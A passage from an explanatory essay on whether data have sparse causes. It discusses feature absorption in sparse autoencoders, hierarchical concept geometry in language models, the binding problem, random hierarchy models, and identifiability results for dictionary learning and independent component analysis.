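They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including some trained on Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main letter units were completely inactive and a single other unit had a dominant effect. It also covers only the first 18 layers of Gemma, since the model later moves the spelling information to another position in the text.

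Spelling features are nested by definition, so this experiment shows what sparse codes do with a hierarchy but provides little evidence about how much of natural text is hierarchical. It also shows that an inactive unit is poor evidence that a feature is absent from the data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses this to define absorption, which occurs when a parent feature's unit is inactive on some of the child feature's samples.

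Not every autoencoder gets far enough to show absorption. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, made artificial data from 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to eight present at once on average, and varied the share of features that were nested. Among 3,500 trained autoencoders, none recovered all the features and none contained a unit that merged two features by a strict criterion. (About a third had too few units to recover everything.)

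In the 200 runs that followed the original protocol, the autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Recovery failed even when all the features were independent, and nesting them made little difference. Chanin and colleagues' problem was much easier, with only four features in 50 dimensions. So hierarchy may not be the reason an autoencoder fails to find "animal".

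### Hierarchy in the geometry of representations

The calculation above assumed that a dog is represented by an animal pattern plus a perpendicular refinement. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that language models represent categories this way. If so, nested features can still add together.

A language model stores an output vector for every token and scores possible next tokens by comparing these vectors with its internal state. Park and colleagues whitened the output vectors, so that they vary equally in all directions. They then computed one vector $\ell$ for each concept from the words that belong to it. For nested concepts they predicted

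$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

They reason that changing one kind of animal to another should not affect whether the text is about an animal. They report that tests on Gemma and LLaMA-3 support the theory. The tests used more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that links English words by relations such as "is a kind of".

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that the same pictures appear where they shouldn't: for joy and sadness, for categories made of random words, and for output vectors that had never been trained. They attributed this to whitening, which makes vectors as perpendicular as possible, and to the fact that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

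A version of one of their examples shows the problem. Suppose whitening has made the vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of three unrelated tokens perpendicular and of length one. We can invent a category that contains all three tokens and represent it by the average of their vectors, $m = (a+b+c)/3$. Then $m \cdot a = 1/3$ and $m \cdot m = 1/3$, so $m \cdot (a - m) = 0$. The invented category passes the test for a hierarchy just because its word list includes the token $a$.

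High dimension alone doesn't explain the result, though. If the animal and mammal vectors were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine in Park and colleagues' test would be −0.71 rather than 0. In a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique, one of the Park team reported estimating vectors for both sadness and joy. The corresponding cosine had a magnitude of 0.68, so this pair fails the test, as it should.

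In their reply, the team also conceded that the original experiments lacked good baselines, and described a better one. They estimated the parent and child vectors from separate parts of the data, so that one word list no longer contained the other. The perpendicularity remained with the real output vectors but disappeared with shuffled ones. I think this answers the objection about overlapping lists, though the critics were right about the original experiments.

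The geometry that survives seems to come from the text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used nearly the same table of word associations that explained the circle of months. They found that the average association between two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between them. For a small taxonomy of organisms, they fitted

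$$M(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\, d},$$

where $d$ is the number of links.

This is enough to produce a hierarchy in the word vectors. For example, a symmetric tree might have "organism" at the top, plants and animals below it, and flowers, trees, birds and fish at the bottom. If the plant branch gets positive numbers and the animal branch negative ones, the two branches' contributions to any word outside them cancel, so multiplying by the table preserves the split. With the fitted values, the eigenvalue is about 2.7 for the split between plants and animals and about 1.8 for the split between birds and fish. Larger eigenvalues correspond to more prominent directions, so broad distinctions are more prominent than fine ones.

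Nava and Wyart found this order in simple word vectors and in Gemma's output vectors, for many small trees sampled from WordNet. Vectors computed from the fitted curve alone also came close to passing Park and colleagues' test. The geometry therefore doesn't require the language model to have a special mechanism for hierarchies.

This is useful evidence about the data because it locates the hierarchy in the word counts. But Nava and Wyart left out words that were ambiguous within their vocabulary, and turned WordNet's network into a tree by choosing one parent for each word. Their calculation also uses associations that weaken with distance, rather than features that are present or absent. So the geometry supports nested categories in text, but it doesn't show that the causes of text are sparse.

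### Codes that keep the parent active

If a modeller knows the hierarchy, changing the penalty can remove the incentive for absorption. Plascencia traces the idea to Jenatton and colleagues' work on tree-structured sparse coding, in which a child atom should be active only if its parent is. One version of the penalty is

$$\Omega(a) = \sum_{g} \max_{i \in g} |a_i|,$$

where each group $g$ contains one atom and all of its descendants. Here the groups are {animal, dog} and {dog}. Once the dog atom has a coefficient of 1, the first group already costs 1, so raising the animal atom to 1 adds nothing.

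| Average penalty per sample | Separate "animal" and "dog" | "Animal" silent for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active atoms | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Sum of coefficients, atoms of length one | 0.12 | 0.108 |
| Tree-structured penalty, atoms of length one | 0.12 | 0.137 |

The tree penalty reverses the order because the absorbed dog atom needs a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, which counts in both groups. But someone has to supply the tree, and the method then favours codes that follow it even if the data do not.

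Matryoshka sparse autoencoders don't need to be given a tree of features in advance. In the version by Bussmann and colleagues, a small set of units is trained to reconstruct the data alone, as are progressively larger sets that each include the previous one. If the smallest set has an "animal" unit but no "dog" unit, keeping "animal" silent for a dog leaves a squared error of 2, while activating it leaves 1. Plascencia reports that when Bussmann and colleagues tested this on data generated from a tree of features, ordinary autoencoders absorbed the parent features and Matryoshka autoencoders did so less.

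A second Matryoshka design nests the limit on active units instead of the dictionary, so the code must work with a few active units and also with more. Matching pursuit instead picks units one at a time, much as Perrinet's algorithm did with edges. Costa and colleagues found that matching pursuit captured hierarchical structure that ordinary autoencoders missed in artificial data.

The gains are less consistent on representations of real images. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of autoencoder in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* For all but the one with a built-in hierarchy, they used 500,000 images to find pairs of units where one unit's activity usually implied the other's, and linked them as child and parent. They then evaluated the links on another 500,000 images. The table gives the results for five of the six autoencoders on CLIP,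 a model trained to match images with captions.

| Autoencoder | Units in the hierarchy | Parent–child links | Units at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a fixed number of active units | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested activity limits | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Built-in two-level hierarchy | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
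| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nested activity limits clearly did best, producing about 14 times as many deep units as the ordinary autoencoder. Nested dictionaries reduced absorption, but mostly learned abstract features without clear levels. Matching pursuit produced no hierarchy on CLIP because it makes similar units less likely to be active together. The built-in hierarchy guaranteed thousands of links, but its children were generally no more specific than their parents.

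Grandien and colleagues also found a softer kind of absorption, in which parent and child were both active but the parent tended to weaken as the child grew stronger. This persisted in the Matryoshka designs. They suggest that a less sparse code with consistent parents may be more useful than a sparser one without them.

Some of the links did not join a kind of thing to its broader category. One group put swimming pools and billiards under "pool", presumably because the captions use the same word for both. Another put angels among the birds. Even when one feature always implies another, the first may not be a kind of the second, as when every photograph of a snorkel might contain water. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) therefore add a condition on how parent and child jointly reconstruct the data. They report that their autoencoder learns hierarchical pairs significantly better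 than existing autoencoders.

### Sparse causes that are not independent

Features like "dog" and "animal" aren't independent, because one implies the other. The data can still have sparse causes, since nested features can be rare, only a few can be active at once, and their contributions can add together. The link weights in Garrigues and Olshausen's model of image patches allow sparse features to depend on one another, and a tree is a stricter form of that dependence.

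A modeller can restore independence by choosing different hidden variables, such as a switch for "animal" that is on 10% of the time and an independent switch for "dog, if there is an animal" that is on 20% of the time. A dog appears when both are on, which happens in 2% of samples. Plascencia's artificial data use pairs of switches like these. But the switches multiply, so the model is no longer additive, and the second switch has no effect in the 90% of samples without an animal.

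The other option is the absorbed code, whose features are "animal other than a dog" and "dog". These never occur together, but if they were independent they would do so in only 0.16% of samples. Their correlation is −0.04, compared with 0.43 for "animal" and "dog", so they are much closer to independent. They are also additive and sparser, which makes them the better description by the standards of the sparse-feature model, and they generate exactly the same data.

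With the absorbed code, people no longer have a single unit to check for animals. If cats also get an atom, $f_1 + f_3$, its cosine with the dog atom is 0.5, because both contain the animal pattern. This overlap preserves the resemblance between cats and dogs in the dictionary, but no active unit marks it. Whether this is a distortion depends on whether we want "animal" as a feature, and neither the data nor the sparsity penalty gives a reason for wanting it.

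## What happens when meaning depends on how parts are combined?

Even when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", their patterns can add together, so a list of the features present still describes a sample fully. A list isn't enough when the meaning also depends on how the features are combined. A picture of a red square beside a blue circle contains the features red, square, blue and circle, but so does a picture of a blue square beside a red circle. Similarly, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words. If each word adds a fixed pattern to the data, the two sentences produce the same sum, because the order of addition doesn't matter. This is known as the binding problem. A description has to record which features belong together as well as which are present.

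With ten colours and ten shapes, there are 4,050 ways to choose two objects that differ in both colour and shape. But there are only 45 × 45 = 2,025 lists of two colours and two shapes, so each list fits two scenes. With three objects, each list fits six scenes, and with five it fits 120.

Features that include a position avoid some of this. "Red on the left" and "square on the left" clearly belong to the same object. The edges in a learned image dictionary have positions too. In a sentence, features can include a grammatical role instead.

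### Features with roles

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn considered role features in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, as part of an argument about whether the mind is a network of simple units. These features turn "John loves Mary" into the set {John as agent, loves, Mary as patient}, where the agent acts and the patient is acted on. "Mary loves John" becomes a different set.

The difficulty returns with two clauses. The sentence "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has two agents, two verbs and two patients, and nothing in the set of features links a particular agent to a particular verb. The same set also fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", and it fits four pairs of clauses in total. A set from three clauses would fit 36 combinations.

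More specific features, such as "John as the agent of loving Mary", would fix this, but would require about as many features as there are sentences. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, 2,100 role features cover every simple clause, while one feature per clause would require 100 million. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that even these features could not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from the sentence with cause and effect reversed.

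Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is based on what they call systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised English from a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, but this never happens with native speakers. They conclude that people build sentences from parts that can fill the same positions, and that thoughts must have parts too. Vocabulary is different, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

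This is an argument about minds, so it applies only partly to data. A collection of texts might contain a sentence hundreds of times and never contain its reverse. But the argument does show that if every clause is a separate rare feature, the list of features could be very sparse and describe every sentence correctly, yet contain no information about how "John loves the girl" is related to "the girl loves John".

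### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed a reply that keeps vectors. Each part of a structure is a filler, such as "dog", in a role, such as "agent". Both have vectors, $f$ and $r$, and their tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table of every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

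$$\psi = \sum_k f_k \otimes r_k.$$

For example, let "dog" be $(1,0)$ and "man" $(0,1)$, and let the agent role be $(1,0)$ and the patient role $(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\text{dog bites man} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{man bites dog} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the word vectors would give $(1,1)$ for both. If the role vectors are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying the table by a role's vector gives exactly that role's filler, because the other terms are zero.

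Multiplying fillers by roles produces large tables. A filler of 300 numbers and a role of 20 need a table of 6,000, and putting a phrase inside another phrase multiplies the size again.

The tables still add, but the features don't, because the pattern "dog" contributes now depends on its role. (Occlusion breaks additivity too.) A modeller can restore the sum by making "dog as agent" a separate atom. With 1,000 nouns and 20 roles, that gives 20,000 atoms. Any sentence uses only a few of them, so the result is sparse, but nothing in an ordinary dictionary requires "dog as agent" and "wolf as agent" to have similar patterns. In a tensor product they are similar whenever the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" are.

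The roles also have to be the right ones. Smolensky gives the example of the strings ax, bx, ay and by, with "first letter" and "second letter" as the roles. Adding the patterns for ax and by gives the same total as adding those for ay and bx. Likewise, if the roles are colour and shape, a red square plus a blue circle has the same total as a red circle plus a blue square, which is the original problem. Multiplying "red" directly by "square" would solve it.

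*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that it was generally unclear whether Smolensky's model and several others explained systematicity.

A network can also record order in the strengths of its features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* examines a small language-model-style network that copies ordered pairs. The network encodes order by making one item's feature stronger than the other's, without a separate feature for order. Some units of a sparse autoencoder trained on the network also vary in strength with the order, so recording only which units are on would lose this information.

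### Ten colours and ten shapes

Would a preference for sparsity find the right parts? Suppose every picture contains one object, which has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, and all combinations are equally likely. Each colour and each shape adds a pattern of length one, and all 20 patterns are perpendicular. One dictionary has an atom for each colour and an atom for each shape, while another has an atom for each combination, such as "red square". Both reconstruct every picture perfectly.

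| | Separate atoms | Combined atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the dictionary | 20 | 100 |
| Atoms active in each picture | 2 | 1 |
| Share of pictures in which each atom is active | 10% | 1% |
| Sum of coefficients, atoms of length one | 2 | 1.41 |
| Bits per picture, treating atoms as independent | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| Atoms needed after adding ten textures | 30 | 1,000 |

The combined atoms are rarer, fewer are active at once, and their total coefficient is smaller. They even do better as a probability model. If $M$ atoms are independent and each is active with probability $p$, the cost of recording which ones are active is

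$$M\left[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right] \text{ bits},$$

which gives the fifth row. The true cost is $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits with either dictionary, since there are 100 equally likely pictures. Neither set of atoms is really independent, because exactly one colour and one shape always occur, but the independence assumption does less damage to the combined atoms.

Separate atoms are easier to learn and reuse. After 200 random pictures, a learner has a 13% chance of not having seen a particular combination, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of not having seen a particular colour. A learner with separate atoms can describe the first green triangle it sees. The sparsity penalty doesn't reflect this advantage, because it applies only to active atoms, whatever the size of the dictionary.

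Combined atoms are sometimes appropriate, though. In pictures with several objects, atoms for "red square" and "blue circle" solve the binding problem because, unlike separate atoms for colours and shapes, they record which colour goes with which shape. The penalty favours combined atoms whether or not they are needed to represent the data, so finding them is little evidence that they are.

### What autoencoders learn from pairs

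Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* with two pairs of features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Each sample contained one colour and one shape. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, placing the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting two-dimensional points.

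When the colour and shape in a sample always had equal strength, the autoencoders mostly learned the combinations. Only one of the five training runs in the main example found any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned the combinations even more cleanly. The original features appeared more often, but not reliably, when 75% of samples contained just a colour or just a shape.

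Commenters objected that the original features were not necessarily the true ones. When the two strengths are equal, all the data lie on the two diagonals, so the combinations are the natural description, and one of the researchers agreed. If the strengths $a$ and $b$ are instead independent, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the network stores the features without distortion, the sum of coefficients is $a+b$ with the original features and $\sqrt{2}\max(a,b)$ with the combinations. These sums average 1.00 and 0.94, so the penalty is slightly lower with the combinations.

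If 75% of samples contain a single feature, the averages become 0.63 and 0.77, and the original features have the lower penalty. The autoencoders that still learned combinations had therefore failed to find the best solution. One commenter suspected that this might be happening more generally. By this calculation, the original features have the lower penalty once about 22% of samples contain just one feature.

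Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to learn the original features rather than their combinations when each set has many members, because each combination would then be rare. The calculation for ten colours and ten shapes suggests this depends on the size of the dictionary. With only 20 units, combined atoms would match only a fifth of the pictures. With 50 units, an autoencoder could keep all 20 separate atoms and add 30 combinations, which would reduce the average number of active units from 2 to 1.7. Its "blue" unit would then be inactive for some blue shapes, much as the "animal" unit was inactive for dogs.

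### The random hierarchy model

In real data, combinations are often parts of larger combinations. Edges make up an eye, and eyes, a nose and a mouth make up a face. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, study artificial data with this structure, which they call the random hierarchy model. It generates a sample as follows:

1. Pick one of $n_c$ classes, such as "dog".
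2. Replace the class with a group of $s$ high-level features, using one of the $m$ production rules for that class.
3. Replace each of those features with a group of $s$ lower-level features, using one of its own $m$ rules.
4. Continue until the rules have been applied at $L$ levels. The sample then has $d = s^L$ symbols.

The $m$ groups that can replace the same feature are synonyms. The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. No group can come from two different features, so you can work backwards from the symbols to the class.

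A small instance has two classes, three levels, groups of two, three synonyms per feature and three possible features at each level. It has 6 rules for the classes and 9 at each of the two levels below, or 24 in total. One sample might develop like this:

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Class | A |
| High-level features | P Q |
| Middle-level features | d f e d |
| Symbols | 1 2 3 3 2 1 3 1 |

Here the two d's became the synonyms "1 2" and "3 1", while "2 1" comes from e. Generating the sample takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 rule applications, so each class has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible samples. Together the two classes cover 4,374 of the 6,561 possible strings.

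In this example, the meaning of the symbol 1 depends on the symbol before it. After a 3 it helps make a d, and after a 2 it helps make an e. Each hidden feature therefore depends on a combination of symbols, and in general no weighted sum of the symbols is the same for all of a feature's synonyms.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained neural networks to name the class from the symbols. Networks with enough layers needed about

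$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

examples, whereas two-layer networks needed a number proportional to all the possible samples, $n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$. With ten classes, ten synonyms, three levels and groups of two, that is 10,000 examples against a number proportional to 100 million.

The formula comes from counting how often groups of symbols occur in each class. Within a class, synonyms occur equally often, so a network can recognise them by their matching frequencies if it has enough examples to measure them. With $v$ features per level, there are $mv$ possible groups of symbols at each position. The true differences in frequency between classes have a relative size of about $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$, and the sampling error with $P$ examples is about $(P/n_c m v)^{-1/2}$. The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$. When the researchers changed the rules to remove these differences, even deep networks mostly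 failed, including when trained on more than 90% of all possible samples.

For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues guess that there are three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. This predicts between about 1,000 and 30,000 training examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has counted the synonyms in photographs, and a prediction with such a wide range is easy to match.

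### A hierarchy with empty space

Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, combine the hierarchy with sparsity. At every level they place each informative feature among $s_0$ empty positions, and an empty position produces only more empty positions at the levels below. The share of symbols that are informative is

$$F = (s_0+1)^{-L}.$$

With three levels, groups of two and three empty positions per feature, a sample has 512 positions, of which eight are informative.

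The informative features can move within the empty space around them without changing the class, just as a sketch of a dog still shows a dog if its few lines shift slightly. In earlier experiments, image networks with lower error also responded less to small, smooth distortions of a photograph. Networks trained on the sparse hierarchy show the same relationship, because they need the same number of examples to learn to ignore small movements as to learn the hierarchy.

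Sparsity can also make learning easier. In a network that learns separate weights for each position, the number of examples needed is roughly

$$P^* \sim F^{\frac{\log m}{\log s}-\frac12}\, d^{\frac{\log m}{\log s}+\frac12}.$$

Suppose each sample has 4,096 positions, features combine in groups of two, and each feature has four synonyms. With no empty positions, the hierarchy has 12 levels. With one empty position per feature, it has six levels, and only one symbol in 64 is informative. The network then needs about 512 times fewer examples, partly because it has fewer levels to learn.

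So data can have both sparse and compositional structure. In this example, however, the sparsity is in the positions. Empty space surrounds the parts of the dog, but what those parts represent still depends on how they combine.

### Long-range correlations in text

The hierarchies so far are artificial. One sign of something similar in real text is that the dependence between symbols weakens slowly with distance. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured this dependence with mutual information, the number of bits that one symbol provides about another. It fell roughly as a power of the distance between symbols in English and French text, music by Bach, and the human genome.

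They proved that no Markov process can produce such a decay. In a Markov process, each symbol depends only on the one before it, and the information falls exponentially with distance or levels off at a constant. If it halves at every step, about a thousandth remains after 10 steps and about $10^{-301}$ after 1,000. Adding a hidden state that also follows a Markov process doesn't change this.

A balanced tree can make the information between two symbols fall as a power law with distance, because symbols far apart in the text are much closer in the tree. If every branching doubles the length of the text, two symbols 1,000 positions apart typically share an ancestor about ten levels up. If each extra level halves the information between them, about a thousandth is left, so the information falls as one over the distance.

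This doesn't prove that text has a hierarchy. Lin and Tegmark report that poems accounted for much of the long-range information in the French sample, and that page-layout code did the same in the Wikipedia sample. Topics that run for very different lengths could also produce a slow decay, since a mixture of many exponential curves can resemble a power law over a long range.

Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, checked the argument on about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* whose grammatical trees were already marked. They confirmed the power law between parts of speech along the sentence, but none of the three assumptions behind the explanation held:

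- Information should fall exponentially with distance in the tree. It fell as a power law there too.
- Distance in the sentence should grow exponentially with distance in the tree. It grew only as the 0.72 power, because English sentences branch mostly to the right. Going from 20 to 40 links apart in the tree makes two words about 1.65 times as far apart in the sentence, whereas in a balanced two-way tree it would make them about 1,000 times as far apart.
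- Once the types of two phrases are known, their contents should be independent. The contents of two noun phrases were related even when the phrases were far apart in the tree.

The results for Wikipedia and for Japanese were similar. These results are strong evidence against treating a sentence as a sample from the random hierarchy model, which has balanced trees and independent branches, but not against grammar, whose trees have a different shape. The argument may still work for whole texts, with their paragraphs and chapters, but Nakaishi and colleagues say existing collections with marked discourse structure are too small to test it.

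They also suggest looking at critical phenomena, the long-range correlations that physical systems develop at special temperatures. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports power laws in artificial languages with fixed trees and no apparent temperature tuning. A hierarchy can therefore produce a power law, but observing a power law is still weak evidence of one.

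Language models provide some indirect evidence of hierarchy. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), networks trained on Shakespeare could use more distant relations when they had more data. But any source whose correlations fade slowly with distance could produce the same result, even without a hierarchy.

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) compares networks trained on two artificial languages with Zipf-like word frequencies, one with nested production rules and the other with only local word sequences. It also tracks the same internal mechanisms in OLMo-1B, a model trained on real text, and attributes their development to hierarchy in the data. Because the artificial languages have word frequencies like those of real text, this is a fairer comparison than one with random symbols.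 But similar mechanisms in the networks don't show that real text follows the same rules.

### Partly noised pictures

For photographs, the evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Researchers can add noise to a photograph, stop partway and let the model remove it. The restored picture differs from the original only in its details if they added a little noise, but may show something else if they added a lot.

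*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) analyses this procedure in artificial hierarchical data. Low-level features change gradually as the noise increases, but the probability of recovering the class drops suddenly at a threshold. Beyond the threshold, the new picture can belong to a different class but still contain low-level parts of the old one. Experiments with diffusion models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, supported these predictions.

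A sudden change of class doesn't require a hierarchy, because simple mixtures of separate classes also have a critical range of noise. A more specific prediction of hierarchy is that replacing one high-level feature should change a large region of a picture at once, because that feature controls many lower-level ones. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) finds that in hierarchical data, the regions that change together grow larger near the transition.

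*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) looks for the same effect in photographs, using 344 starting pictures and 128 restorations of each. When the noise had run for 60 to 70% of the full process, changes were correlated across the whole picture, and the total amount of correlation peaked. The class also tended to change at this noise level.

These measurements show that some causes affect an entire photograph and others only small parts of it. That fits a hierarchy well, but a single cause shared by every region, such as the type of scene, would also make distant regions change together. The order in which things change is also partly due to the diffusion process, which removes fine detail before coarse structure because fine detail is weaker in photographs.

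### Is each derivation sparse?

A defender of sparse features could argue instead that the rules are sparse, meaning that each sample uses few of them. In the small instance of the random hierarchy model, each sample uses at most 7 of the 24 rules. With 100 classes, 100 features per level and 100 synonyms, a sample still uses at most 7 rules, out of 30,000.

We can learn very little about the data from that number. In this larger example, all $10^{16}$ possible strings of eight symbols are equally likely, so without class labels the samples are indistinguishable from symbols drawn at random. Yet each sample has a derivation with only seven rule applications. Choosing from a long list guarantees this kind of sparsity, as it did for tokens.

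A list of rules doesn't determine the sample either. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" use the same rules: a sentence is a noun, a verb and a noun, the nouns are "John" and "Mary", and the verb is "loves". To distinguish them, the list also has to include where each rule applies, which again binds fillers to roles.

With a separate feature for every rule at every place in the tree, the larger example has 70,000 features, of which exactly seven are active, and those seven do determine the sample. But a learner then has to discover the same rule again at each place. Experiments by Tomasini and Wyart show that this kind of repetition increases the number of examples needed. With three levels and three empty positions per feature, empty space multiplied that number by about 64 in networks with separate weights for each position, and by about 16 in networks that reused the same weights everywhere.

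The rules aren't independent either, since a rule for "face" can apply only after another rule has produced a face. The number of rule applications also grows with the length of the text. If each rule either joins two parts or chooses a word, a 500-word page needs nearly 1,000 applications, many of which repeat the same common grammatical rules.

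## Can a learned sparse dictionary prove that the data are sparse?

Training can produce a sparse description of almost any data, so a dictionary that uses few atoms per sample proves little. It would mean more if no other dictionary explained the data equally well. Latent features are identifiable if the distribution of the data fixes them uniquely, apart from their order and scale. (Scale is always arbitrary, because doubling an atom and halving its coefficient changes nothing.)

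### Two lamps on a wall

Suppose two lamps light a wall and their brightness varies independently between photographs. Light adds, so after subtracting the average picture, each photograph is

$$x = s_1\varphi_1 + s_2\varphi_2,$$

where $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the lamps' patterns of light and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their departures from average brightness. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are Gaussian with variance 1, so are $t_1 = (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $t_2 = (s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$, which are also independent of each other. The same photograph is then

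$$x = t_1\,\frac{\varphi_1+\varphi_2}{\sqrt2} + t_2\,\frac{\varphi_1-\varphi_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

In this description, one cause brightens both lamps, and the second brightens one and dims the other. Every other rotation fits the photographs equally well, so we can't tell from any number of photographs which patterns belong to the lamps. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) points out that many deep generative models have this problem because they assume Gaussian hidden variables.

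Now suppose the lamps are usually off, and each flashes independently in 1% of photographs. Of the photographs with any light, 99.5% show only one lamp, so the two patterns are easy to find. A flash from either lamp makes both $t_1$ and $t_2$ nonzero, so the rotated causes are no longer independent.

Sparsity makes the lamps easy to tell apart, but it isn't necessary. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) credits Pierre Comon (1994) with the general result that independent causes that add together are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian. Lamps equally likely to have any brightness within some range would meet this condition without being sparse. Finding unique independent components therefore doesn't show that they are sparse.

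A learned dictionary doesn't show that the data are a sum of independent causes either, because Comon's proof that independent component analysis can recover such causes assumes that the data are such a sum. The method also found edges in patches from Zoran and Weiss's miniature dead leaves model, where no patch was a sum of edges.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a uniqueness theorem that relies on sparsity instead of independence. The theorem assumes that each sample is an exact weighted sum of at most $k$ of a dictionary's $m$ atoms, and that two different codes with at most $k$ active atoms never produce the same sample. Given enough suitable samples, any dictionary of $m$ atoms that reproduces all of them exactly, using at most $k$ atoms for each, must be the original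 one, up to the order and scale of its atoms.

The reason is geometric. If $k = 1$, every sample is a multiple of one atom, so the samples lie on $m$ lines through the origin, and each line identifies an atom. If $k = 2$, the samples lie on planes, one for each pair of atoms. The plane for atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane for atoms 1 and 3 in a line, which identifies atom 1. The proof extends this argument to larger $k$.

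Hillar and Sommer show that $k+1$ random samples from each possible combination of $k$ atoms are enough. That is 3 × 45 = 135 samples for 10 atoms with two active, and about 8 × 10¹⁵ for 144 atoms with ten active. They report that computer experiments often succeed with much less data.

The theorem's requirement that every combination occur is a bigger obstacle in natural data. If "dog" never occurs without "animal", some combinations are missing, which is how the absorbed code in an earlier section could describe the same samples with a different dictionary. The theorem also doesn't account for noise or guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the exact solution.

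Most importantly, the result assumes that the data are sparse. It proves that an exact sparse fit to such data finds the dictionary that generated them, but not that data with an approximate sparse fit are sparse. If some error is acceptable, a large enough dictionary can fit any data sparsely, as the bumps on the circle did.

The theorem predicts that if patches of photographs are roughly sparse, the codes learned from them should survive compression, which is a test that photographs could have failed. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that used random weighted sums to compress patches of 16 by 16 pixels to half as many numbers. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked random, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches recovered the familiar edges, so the codes had survived. This result is consistent with strongly compressible patches as well as patches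 whose codes contain exact zeros.

### Independent causes for any data

The theorems above assume that causes add. If causes can instead combine in any smooth, reversible way, any data with a positive density have infinitely many descriptions in terms of independent causes. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains.

The construction goes back to Georges Darmois. For two pixels with brightness $X_1$ and $X_2$, it defines

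$$u_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad u_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

For a given patch, $u_1$ is the share of all patches whose first pixel is no brighter than this patch's. Among patches with the same first pixel value, $u_2$ is the share whose second pixel is no brighter. Whatever $u_1$ is, $u_2$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the two are independent. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes how to continue by conditioning each new variable on all the earlier ones.

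Starting with the second pixel gives a different pair of causes. Almost any smooth combination of the pixels could also be the starting point, and can therefore count as an independent cause.

These causes can even be heavy-tailed, because transforming $u_1$ and $u_2$ separately can give each of them any continuous distribution while keeping them independent. Even Gaussian noise is therefore a nonlinear function of independent heavy-tailed causes. Saying that data have such causes tells us almost nothing about the data unless we also restrict how the causes can combine.

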